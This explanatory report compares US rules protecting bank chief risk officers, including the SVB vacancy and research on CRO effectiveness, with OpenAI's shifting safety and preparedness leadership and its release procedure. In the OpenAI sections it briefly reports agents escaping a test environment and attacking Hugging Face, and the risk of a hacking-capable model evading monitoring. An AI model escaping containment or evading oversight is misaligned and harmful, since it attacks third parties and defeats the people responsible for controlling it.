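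A chief executive who dismissed the CRO without telling the directors would not, by that act alone, have broken either section. However, a board can reserve the decision for itself in the risk committee's charter, and examiners will usually notice when a CRO leaves and can ask why.

### The Comptroller's heightened standards

The OCC fills part of this gap for national banks. After the crisis it drew up stricter expectations for risk management at large banks, which its examiners began to communicate informally in 2010. In 2014 it turned them into written guidelines, now Appendix D to part 30 of its regulations. The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, to smaller banks in the same group as such a bank, and to any other bank whose operations the OCC judges highly complex or unusually risky.

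| | Regulation YY | OCC's heightened standards |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Holding companies with $50bn or more | National banks and other OCC-supervised institutions with $50bn or more |
| Legal form | Regulation ("must") | Guidelines ("should") |
| CRO's position | Reports to the risk committee and the chief executive | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board |
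| Who approves appointment and removal | Nobody named | The board or its risk committee |
| Who approves pay | Nobody named | The board or its risk committee |
| Disagreement with the chief executive | No specific provision | The risk function should tell the board or its risk committee |
| Public notice of a removal | None | None |

The guidelines call the post "Chief Risk Executive" and allow a bank to have several, for instance one for loans and another for operations. Under the guidelines' definition of "independent risk management", the OCC expects the board or its risk committee to approve "all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of a risk executive, as well as the executive's annual pay. This applies to every risk executive at a bank, so a bank couldn't avoid the vote by creating a second post and moving the work there.

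Under the same definition, no executive of a "front line unit" may oversee the risk function. The OCC's definition of these units includes those that provide operational support or technology as well as those that earn revenue. The CRO therefore could not report to the head of trading or, in most banks, the head of technology.

The guidelines are more specific than the Basel principles about when the risk function should take a concern to more senior people. If its assessment of a risk differs significantly from a front line unit's, it should tell the chief executive and the directors. It should also tell the directors if its assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive ignores the bank's risk framework or fails to hold the businesses to it.

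This could matter more to the CRO in the bond-desk dispute than the vote on dismissal. If the CRO and the chief executive differ significantly over how often bad years occur, the CRO should tell the risk committee, even if nobody has broken a limit. The CRO can then say that the guidelines required the report, which makes it harder to treat as disloyalty.

These protections have gaps. Only two members of the bank's board need to be independent, and the guidelines don't bar a chief executive who sits on the board from voting on the CRO. The OCC asks banks to have a procedure for telling it about breached risk limits, but not about the dismissal of a risk executive. A bank that makes up at least 95 percent of its group's assets may also use its parent's risk framework if the framework meets the same minimum standards.

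#### How the OCC can enforce a guideline

"Should" has more force in the OCC's guidelines than in the Basel text because the OCC issued them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. That section lets the OCC prescribe "enforceable" standards, according to its notice on another set of guidelines (OCC, 2026).

If a bank falls short of the guidelines, the OCC may require it to submit, usually within 30 days, a plan for correcting the deficiency. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, the OCC will order it to correct the deficiency. The OCC can enforce the order in federal court and fine a bank that disobeys it.

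If the standards were a regulation, section 39 would require the OCC to demand a plan from every bank that fell short. Because they are guidelines, the OCC can choose whether to demand one. That discretion lets examiners overlook a trivial lapse, but it also lets a Comptroller who dislikes the standards leave them in place and seldom use them.

### What a listed company must report on Form 8-K

Securities law may also require public disclosure. American companies with publicly traded securities file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when certain events occur. Item 5.02 covers the departure of directors and certain officers, and the company generally has four business days to file.

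The item covers the principal executive officer, the president, the principal financial, accounting and operating officers, and anyone who performs similar functions. This list includes neither chief risk officers nor heads of safety. The item also covers "named executive officers", the people whose individual pay the company had to disclose in its most recent filing on executive pay. They are normally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers, and sometimes one or two who left during the year.

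A bank must therefore report a CRO's departure under Item 5.02 only if the CRO was paid enough to be a named executive officer. Some banks' CROs are in this group, but at many banks the heads of the largest businesses fill those places. A CRO who joined after the last pay disclosure will usually not be in the group either, so a bank could hire a CRO in the spring and dismiss them in the autumn without filing anything under Item 5.02. The rule serves investors who want to follow the best-paid executives and was not designed to protect risk officers.

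When a company must report an officer's departure, it only has to disclose that the officer left and the date. If a director resigns over a disagreement, the company must describe the disagreement, but this requirement does not cover officers. A bank that dismisses a CRO who was a named executive officer might therefore file two sentences thanking them for their service, without explaining the dismissal.

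The same test applies to a head of safety at a listed company, but it is harder for them to meet. Only "executive officers" can be named executive officers, and the SEC reserves that term for the president, vice presidents in charge of a main business or function, and others who make policy for the company. Someone two or three levels below the chief executive is unlikely to qualify. If the lab is a subsidiary, its people can qualify only if they make policy for the listed parent. A private lab with no duty to report to the SEC does not file a Form 8-K for any departure.

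### How the rules stood in late 2026

Since early 2025, American regulators have withdrawn a proposal to extend these standards and proposed limiting them to a few banks. They have also changed what examiners may do about poor risk management.

#### The FDIC's abandoned proposal

The FDIC, unlike the Fed and the OCC, has no corporate governance guidelines for the banks it supervises, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The FDIC's proposed *Guidelines Establishing Standards for Corporate Governance and Risk Management for Covered Institutions* (2023) would have applied to banks with $10 billion or more in assets, a fifth of the OCC's threshold. The agency published the proposal a few months after several large banks failed, and argued that poor governance had contributed to the failures. Its board approved the proposal three to two.

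Travis Hill, one of the two dissenters, was leading the FDIC when it withdrew the proposal in March 2025. In its withdrawal notice, *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2025), the agency accepted that sound governance matters at banks of all sizes. But it said the proposal was too prescriptive, focused too much on process, and confused the work of directors with that of managers. Bankers had made similar criticisms of the Basel draft in 2015.

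The FDIC also found that parts of the proposal conflicted with state law, which governs directors' duties in most companies. Critics had objected especially to a clause asking directors to consider the interests of depositors, customers and the public as well as shareholders. None of these objections applies strongly to having directors vote on the CRO's removal, because boards ordinarily make decisions about senior appointments. The FDIC still dropped the whole package, and would need to issue a new proposal if it changed its mind.

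#### The OCC's plan to cover only the largest banks

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. By the OCC's count, the number of institutions covered would fall from 38 to eight. Some of these belong to the same group, so the number of separate banking organisations covered would fall from 31 to five. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank, but it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances".

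The OCC (2025) argued that the standards were extremely prescriptive and that only the largest and most complex banks might justify the burden. It said other banks could instead design arrangements to suit their own business, and their boards could spend more time on strategy and the main risks. It also said examiners could turn from checking procedures to looking for risks that might cause serious losses. The OCC cited 2023 congressional testimony by Jeremy Newell, who said that supervisors had come to examine processes rather than the financial risks those processes were supposed to control.

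In Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, a law firm welcomed the plan and complained that the OCC could interpret the existing standards almost any way it chose. Michael Barr, a former Fed vice chair for supervision, takes the opposite view of supervision in general, arguing that examiners need to act on weak management before it leads to losses. The bond-desk example supports him, because an examiner who waited for financial evidence would have none until the bad year.

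The OCC's case is also stronger for some parts of the standards than for others. An annual self-assessment by the board and a complete inventory of the bank's processes take a lot of time, while a vote on the CRO's removal takes perhaps an hour every few years. The OCC included the provisions on when the risk function should go to the chief executive and the board among its examples of excessive detail, but not the vote on removal. It would still lift both for banks below the new threshold.

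The OCC noted that other rules, including section 252.33 of Regulation YY, already address governance, and asked whether its standards duplicated the Fed's. They do not duplicate the Fed's rules on removing a CRO. Under the OCC's current standards, the directors of a national bank with $300 billion in assets should approve the dismissal of its risk executive. Under the proposal, the bank's holding company would still need a CRO who reports to the risk committee, but neither agency would expect the directors to vote on a dismissal.

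The OCC asked whether some of the standards should continue to apply to the banks it would release, and suggested keeping those on developing and recruiting senior staff. These include the board's role in appointing the CRO, but the clause on removal is elsewhere in the guidelines and would have to be kept separately. The OCC also asked whether to rescind the standards altogether, even for the largest banks. Comments closed on 2 March 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the threshold still seems to be $50 billion.

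The asset threshold could also rise or fall under a later Comptroller. According to the OCC, its companion guidelines on how banks should plan for recovery from a crisis applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets when it issued them in 2016, $250 billion after 2018, and $100 billion after October 2024.

#### A narrower test for examiners

Even the banks that keep the heightened standards may feel less pressure to follow them. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule, effective 2 November, on when examiners may use two of their main tools. One is formal enforcement against an "unsafe or unsound practice". The other is a "matter requiring attention", a finding that a bank must correct and report to its board.

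National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and has caused, or is likely to cause, material harm to the bank's finances, or if it puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. To issue a matter requiring attention, examiners must reasonably expect such harm or find an actual violation of banking law or regulation. They may mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank need not act on or show to its directors.

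If the chief executive of a profitable bank dismissed the CRO without the directors' vote, an examiner would struggle to show that the missing vote was likely to cause a material loss. The examiner could try to treat the missing vote as a violation, which requires no proof of harm, but the bank might answer that a guideline is neither a law nor a regulation. The OCC could still demand a plan under section 39, because the new definition of unsafe or unsound practices belongs to a different section of the Act. It might choose not to, given what it has written about its own standards.

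Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the rule does not change the standards of prudent risk management or reduce the personal liability of directors and officers. The Fed did not join the other agencies in making the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance to its examiners.

#### The Fed's thresholds

Regulation YY had not changed by early December 2026, but its thresholds may change. In October, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced that the Fed would consider raising fixed-dollar thresholds to reflect inflation and economic growth, and then adjusting them every five years. She reasoned that a fixed figure gradually stops reflecting the judgement behind it, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The Fed would also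 reconsider how it divides large banks into tiers. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was still developing the threshold proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

A fair argument for indexing is that a bank that has grown only as fast as the economy is no more dangerous than before. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Cowen, told clients the change would keep such banks from falling under stricter supervision. But a one-time increase could release banks that regulators had deliberately included, depending on which year the Fed starts counting from.

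The Fed has less freedom to change the risk committee requirement than the CRO requirement. The Dodd-Frank Act sets the $50 billion threshold at which publicly traded holding companies must have a risk committee, so only Congress can raise it. The Fed created the CRO requirement by regulation, so it could raise the CRO threshold, or drop the requirement, by amending that regulation.

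## Whether independent risk officers make banks safer

The American proposals would release about 30 institutions from the rule that directors should vote on a CRO's removal. How much that matters depends on whether such rules reduced risk. Researchers have relied mainly on banks' public filings, which may include a CRO's rank, pay or reporting line but rarely include who could dismiss the CRO. The main studies therefore test whether a bank had a CRO, how senior the CRO was or to whom the CRO reported, but not the rules on removal.

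### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, is the best-known evidence in favour of strong CROs. Ellul and Yerramilli scored the risk functions of 72 listed American bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

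The score combines six facts. Four are about the CRO: whether the company had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are about the board committee responsible for risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

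Ellul and Yerramilli measured a company's risk each year by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days. The typical figure was 4.7 percent. Over 1995–2010, a score one standard deviation higher in one year went with falls 5.4 to 13.2 percent smaller in the next, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the typical fall from 4.7 percent to between 4.4 and 4.1 percent.

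The same pattern held in the financial crisis. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had falls about 11 percent smaller in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warned readers to be very cautious about the size of the crisis-year effects, partly because the link was stronger then than in normal years.

The index measures a CRO's stature better than their independence. A highly paid executive officer scores well even if the chief executive can dismiss them at will. The result is also hard to credit to the CRO alone. When the two economists replaced the index with separate measures of the CRO's relative pay and the board's oversight, the smaller share-price falls of 2007–08 were associated mainly with better board oversight. Over the longer period, neither measure was significantly linked to risk once they compared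 each company only with itself over time.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) came closer to testing independence in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected governance data on 372 American banks for 2006 and compared it with the banks' share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of their other measures of risk governance, including whether the bank had a risk committee, were not significantly related to performance.

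This supports the Basel Committee's preference for a reporting line to the board, but it is a single result from an 18-month period. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a CRO on their executive board, so the groups with different reporting lines were probably small. The study measured returns and profits rather than risk. The banks that did best in 2008 might have looked mediocre in 2005 because, as Aebi and colleagues pointed out, a CRO who holds a bank back in a boom may leave its shareholders with lower returns than they would get elsewhere.

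They also treated the two reporting lines as alternatives, but the Federal Reserve requires both. Their result does not show whether adding a reporting line to the chief executive weakens the one to the board.

They also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse, which complicates the case for having the CRO report to the board. They suggested that before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholder wealth by taking risks that seemed worthwhile at the time. If the CRO in the bond-desk example took the $120 million limit to a board like that, the directors might well side with the desk.

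### Why cautious banks complicate the evidence

Comparing banks with strong and weak CROs raises a selection problem, because a chief executive who dislikes risk may also be more likely to hire a strong CRO. Suppose the chief executive of one bank would have refused the $120 million limit herself, and she also hires a respected CRO and pays him well. The chief executive of a second bank approves every such request and keeps a junior CRO to satisfy the regulators. A researcher will find that the bank with the strong CRO takes less risk, even though neither CRO changed any decisions.

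A simple comparison of banks can also understate the benefit of a strong CRO, because naturally riskier banks may be more likely to hire one. A bank that plans to trade heavily has more reason to do so than a bank that mostly makes home loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at companies with less capital, larger derivatives businesses, and chief executives whose pay rose when the share price became more volatile.

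The two economists used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test which tendency was stronger. The banks that fared worst in the crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and improved them no faster than other banks did, although they should have strengthened them most if banks chose their risk functions to suit their risks. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its losses and its choice of CRO, a form of selection that would make CROs look more effective than they are.

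Researchers can control for a bank's lasting caution or recklessness by comparing the bank only with itself in other years. The 13.2 percent figure comes from such a comparison. But a bank's attitude to risk can change. For example, a new chief executive might both cut risk and promote the CRO. To account for that, researchers need something that strengthened the risk function for reasons unrelated to the bank's own appetite for risk.

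To test their result, Ellul and Yerramilli used the improvement in scores at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. This improvement helped predict a bank's own score in later years, and they argued that it should not otherwise affect the bank's risk. The result held. However, Congress loosened restrictions on banks' activities in 1999, and banks of similar size may have moved into the same new businesses, which could have changed their risk whatever their CROs did. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong risk functions restrained risk-taking, but also that changing attitudes affected both risk functions and risk-taking, and they found it difficult to separate these two effects.

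### Banks that the law forced to appoint a CRO

A legal requirement offers a cleaner test, because appointing a CRO only when the law requires it is not a sign that a bank is cautious. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the Dodd-Frank Act for such a test. It compared banks that lacked a CRO or a risk committee when Congress passed the Act with banks of the required size that already had one. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group's risk from the change in the other's, which removes the effects of the Act's other provisions if they affected both groups equally.

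Requiring a bank to set up a risk committee had no significant effect on the volatility of its shares. Requiring it to appoint a CRO significantly increased volatility, by 23 percent of the median level relative to the comparison group.

That figure rests on a comparison of only four banks that had to appoint a CRO with 19 that already had one. Shares in the 19 banks had also become more volatile during the 2008 crisis than shares in the other four, so their volatility could fall further when markets calmed down, which made the four look worse by comparison. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the CRO effect was no longer significant.

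The final article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, appeared in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2024. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a 2023 post by the same authors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the results of 120 versions of their tests, with data up to 2018. Risk fell significantly in 3 percent of them, no more than chance would produce, and rose significantly in 14 percent. The other 83 percent showed no significant change.

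The study also used regression discontinuity, comparing banks just above the legal threshold with banks just below it. These banks should differ only in their legal duties. For risk committees, which the Act then required at $10 billion in assets, the comparison again showed no effect. There were too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to run the same test for CROs.

These are the best study designs yet applied to the question, but they provide little evidence about independence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive's title contained the word "risk", and they could not tell from public filings whether that person reported to the risk committee. One explanation they considered for their findings was that a bank could comply by giving someone the title but no authority. They regarded their findings as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's because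 other features of risk management may matter more than having a CRO.

#### Voluntary and forced risk committees

The most recent major study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), distinguished banks that set up a risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act from banks that did so because of it. Banks that had to adopt a committee did not become less risky, but those that had chosen one were less risky, especially if the committee's members had more expertise in risk.

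"Less risky" depends on the measure, however. Between 2003 and 2018, the voluntary adopters' shares had smaller extreme falls but were more volatile from day to day. These banks also chose to have a committee, so selection may again explain the results.

The paper's explanation is that risk committees suit large, complex banks, whose dangers do not show up in ordinary accounts. A simple lender's audit committee can see most of what it needs in figures on bad loans. If this is right, the Act forced committees mainly on the banks with the least use for them, and the lack of any effect there is weak evidence of what would happen if a complex bank abolished its committee.

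They also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees and concluded that these committees actively monitored management rather than merely approving its proposals. The chairs had an obvious interest in saying so. They also complained that tasks required by regulators left less time for monitoring, which gives some support to the OCC's argument that its standards focus too much on process.

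The finding on expertise fits the JPMorgan case. When the bank suffered its London loss in 2012, its risk committee had three members. According to Bank Director, one was the president of a natural history museum, another ran a manufacturing and technology company, and the third had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. Robert Burns, then an FDIC official, told the magazine that having a committee and a CRO did very little by itself to convince him that a board was overseeing its bank adequately.

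### CROs who encouraged risk-taking

For *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed CROs later made more use of new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets.

They offered two explanations. One is that the CROs wanted to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in a release from the American Sociological Association that CROs came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money, and promoted derivatives as a way of taking risk up to the permitted limit. The other is "moral licensing", in which people behave less carefully because they feel they, or their organisation, have already done something responsible. Traders may have policed themselves less once the bank had appointed someone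 to do it for them.

The study's measure of risk is questionable because banks use derivatives to reduce risk as well as to take it, and large holdings do not necessarily lead to large losses. The selection problem is serious here too, since a bank that intends to expand in derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first. In a University of Toronto account, Pernell said that hiring CROs "led to" more risky behaviour, a stronger claim than this kind of evidence can support. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant change in derivatives trading at banks that the law forced to appoint CROs, but with only four such banks they would have struggled to detect one.

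Even so, the first explanation suggests that rules on independence cannot fix a CRO's own appetite for risk. A board can protect its CRO from the chief executive and still have chosen someone who thinks an unused limit is wasted. In the bond-desk example, that CRO would recommend the $120 million without any pressure.

### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and, in 2020 and 2021, put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid low interest. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 the bank sold some of them at a loss, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit, which gave them good reason to withdraw it quickly. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

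Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, SVB Financial Group, went about eight months of 2022 without a permanent CRO. It had over $200 billion in assets, well above the threshold at which the Federal Reserve requires a CRO. The OCC's standards did not apply because the bank had a state charter.

| Date | What happened | What the American rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | The company began discussing a change of role with its CRO, Laura Izurieta | No vote by the directors |
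| 29 April 2022 | Izurieta stopped serving as CRO | A CRO in post, but no deadline for finding one; a Form 8-K only if she was a "named executive officer" |
| July to September 2022 | The company had no permanent CRO for the whole quarter | A report from the CRO to the risk committee at least once a quarter |
| 1 October 2022 | Izurieta left the company | No explanation to the Federal Reserve |
| Early January 2023 | The company announced that Kim Olson was its new CRO | Experience of managing risk at a large financial firm, but no approval by regulators |
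| 3 March 2023 | The company's proxy statement gave the dates of Izurieta's departure | Disclosure of the pay of top executives, including some who had left |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed | |

SVB's proxy statement, the document a listed company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, gave the date Izurieta stopped serving as CRO. It was published ten months after that date and a week before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's examiners dealt with the company throughout the year and would have known much earlier.

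The clearest conflict with the rules is the missing quarterly report. The company had no permanent CRO to give one between July and September 2022, so it met the requirement only if an interim arrangement counted. The risk committee was still active, meeting 18 times in 2022 compared with seven times in 2021.

The Basel principles would have called for further steps if the company had removed Izurieta, but it described the change as a transition, and the dates alone do not show who initiated it.

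#### What the Federal Reserve concluded

Michael Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published on 28 April 2023. He called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and gave four main conclusions. The bank's directors and executives had failed to manage its risks. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did find problems, they did not make sure that the bank fixed them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve had also made supervision less effective by loosening its rules after 2018 and encouraging a less assertive approach.

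The CRO vacancy is not among the review's four conclusions. Much of its evidence concerns decisions the company made before the vacancy began. The company had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, Izurieta's last month as CRO, it dealt with one such breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. The change reduced the measured risk without changing the company's bond holdings. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

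#### What the vacancy can explain

The vacancy cannot explain why the bank bought the bonds, because the bank had a CRO at the time. The vacancy also cannot explain why so many depositors had uninsured balances or why the directors had accepted years of breached limits.

The vacancy may have made the bank slower to respond. The upper end of the Federal Reserve's target for interest rates rose from 0.5 percent when Izurieta stepped down to 4.5 percent when the company announced her successor. To support its short-term profits, the company also removed most of its hedges against rising rates during 2022. A CRO with enough authority might have objected to that, or urged the directors to raise new capital while investors were still willing to provide it. But the CRO would have had no power to insist, and by the summer the bonds had lost so much value that selling them would have meant admitting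 a large loss.

The selection problem also applies to a single bank. Directors who tolerate eight months without a CRO may also be inclined to tolerate breached limits. If so, the vacancy was a symptom of the weakness that brought down the bank, and filling it sooner might have changed little.

A required vote on Izurieta's removal would probably have made no difference either, because there is no sign that SVB's directors wanted to keep her. A deadline for appointing a successor would have been more useful. Britain's 12-week limit on unapproved stand-ins, for example, would have run out around 22 July 2022, when most of that year's interest-rate rises were still to come.

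## OpenAI's head of safety and preparedness leads

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company spent about eight months without a permanent CRO. OpenAI spent at least ten months of 2025 and early 2026 without a head of preparedness, the person who leads its work on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI also has a head of safety systems, whose wider remit includes training models to behave as intended. Both posts changed hands in 2026, and OpenAI placed the people who assess catastrophic risk under the head of safety systems, who reports to an executive in charge of research.

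### The reporting line since July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. Wired broke the news on 10 July and described a staff memo from Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who already led alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams there, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

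On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety", according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson did not call Jain "interim". OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have just shortened her title.

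| Level | Holder | Latest dated account |
|---|---|---|
| Leads for particular catastrophic risks | Not named | 18 August 2026 |
| Head of safety | Saachi Jain | 18 August 2026 |
| Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | 10 July 2026 |
| Chief research officer | Mark Chen, if Glaese reports to him | Unconfirmed |
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | |

Glaese probably reports to Chen, since she is a vice president of research and he announced her new role, but neither the published accounts of his memo nor the August statement names her manager. If she does and Chen reports to Altman, Jain is three steps below the chief executive and the leads for particular risks are four steps below. If Glaese reports directly to Altman, they are each one step closer. The CRO of a large American bank holding company reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. OpenAI has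 not described a separate reporting line from Jain to its directors.

No later change to this line appears to have become public by late November 2026. An employee whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October wrote that he had been called to a meeting with the "head of safety", whom he did not name, so somebody still held the post then.

### The head of preparedness since 2023

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023, and Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led it until summer 2024. Three people, including Mądry, have led the work, and OpenAI moved each of them to other duties.

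| Change | Date | How the public learned of it | Board approval disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry moves to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces him | July 2024 | A report in The Information | None |
| Candela leaves the post | About late March 2025 | Candela's LinkedIn post, three weeks later | None |
| OpenAI advertises the post | December 2025 | Altman's post on X | Not applicable |
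| Dylan Scandinaro arrives from Anthropic | February 2026 | Altman's posts on X and press reports | None |
| Scandinaro moves to work on self-improving AI | By August 2026 | A report in the Financial Times | None |

The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had made no public announcement when it removed Mądry. Days after the removal, several US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns at the company. An anonymous former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one person's opinion, but it would explain why the reassignment alarmed people outside the team.

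Candela's departure looks more like his own choice. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had drifted away from hands-on work since becoming a manager in 2009, and was now an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the company's new safety framework. OpenAI published the framework the day after his post, about three weeks after he left the job.

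OpenAI did not fill the post at once. The spokesperson said it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and brought all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Nine months after Candela left, Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness, warning that the job would be stressful and that whoever took it would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". The salary was $555,000 plus equity, Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. The equity gives the holder a personal stake in OpenAI's commercial success, much like the desk head's bonus, though its size is not public.

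Scandinaro got the job in February 2026. He still held it in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, and by August he was working on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. TNW called this work narrower than preparedness and probably harder.

A rule covering only dismissals would not have applied to any of these changes, because Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro each stayed at OpenAI. The Basel Committee's clause on "other changes to the CRO position" would have required each change to go to the directors. OpenAI's directors may have discussed the changes in private, but the company has never said so.

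Agarwal also left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The Safety Advisory Group's chair is supposed to rotate, so she may already have handed over the role. Either way, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the person who had chaired the committee on safety governance in 2025 all left OpenAI or changed jobs within about two months. One of Axios' sources saw that summer's departures across the company as an overdue removal of weak leaders.

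### Whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. This was a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TNW's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described the change as streamlining.

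OpenAI's spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and described the research leaders who report to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

The two accounts agree that separate specialists handle separate risks, and differ mainly on whether specialists who share a boss are still a team. For independence, it matters more whether anyone's main job is catastrophic risk as a whole, as Scandinaro's was. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain is the most junior person who sees all three risks together, and she also runs the rest of the safety organisation.

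Somebody needs that wider view because the risks interact. In the bond-desk example, only the CRO could see that the bank's loans and bonds would lose money in the same year. OpenAI has identified a similar link between its risk categories. A model skilled enough at hacking and able to act by itself for long periods might evade the company's monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's defences against every other risk.

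The new arrangement is defensible too. TNW noted that people can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget about them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers know the models better. OpenAI had a single head until March 2025, spread the work across teams for the rest of that year, hired a single head again in February 2026, and divided the work once more in July. Four arrangements in sixteen months would probably worry a bank supervisor more than any one of them, because nobody held the job long enough to build much authority.

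### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) sets out the formal procedure for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each risk category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping people with basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk with no ready precedent. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

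#### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

Before a release, staff report to the Safety Advisory Group on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. Its recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

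In the earlier example of a disputed launch, the advisory group could support the head of safety's request for six more weeks, but Altman or his designee could still approve the launch. Either could also decide without hearing from the group, since the framework does not let the group "filibuster". The framework does not bar the designee from also running research or products.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. A chief executive who finds a member too cautious can therefore wait for the term to end rather than remove them. Regular turnover brings in fresh judgement, which is OpenAI's stated reason for it, but it also gives members less security than a bank CRO whose removal requires a vote.

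The group is also supposed to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for routine launches, but in a close case it puts some pressure on the group to find an alternative to delay.

The framework leaves limited room for the head of product's argument that a competitor will release first. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A prediction that a competitor is about to release one would not be enough. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

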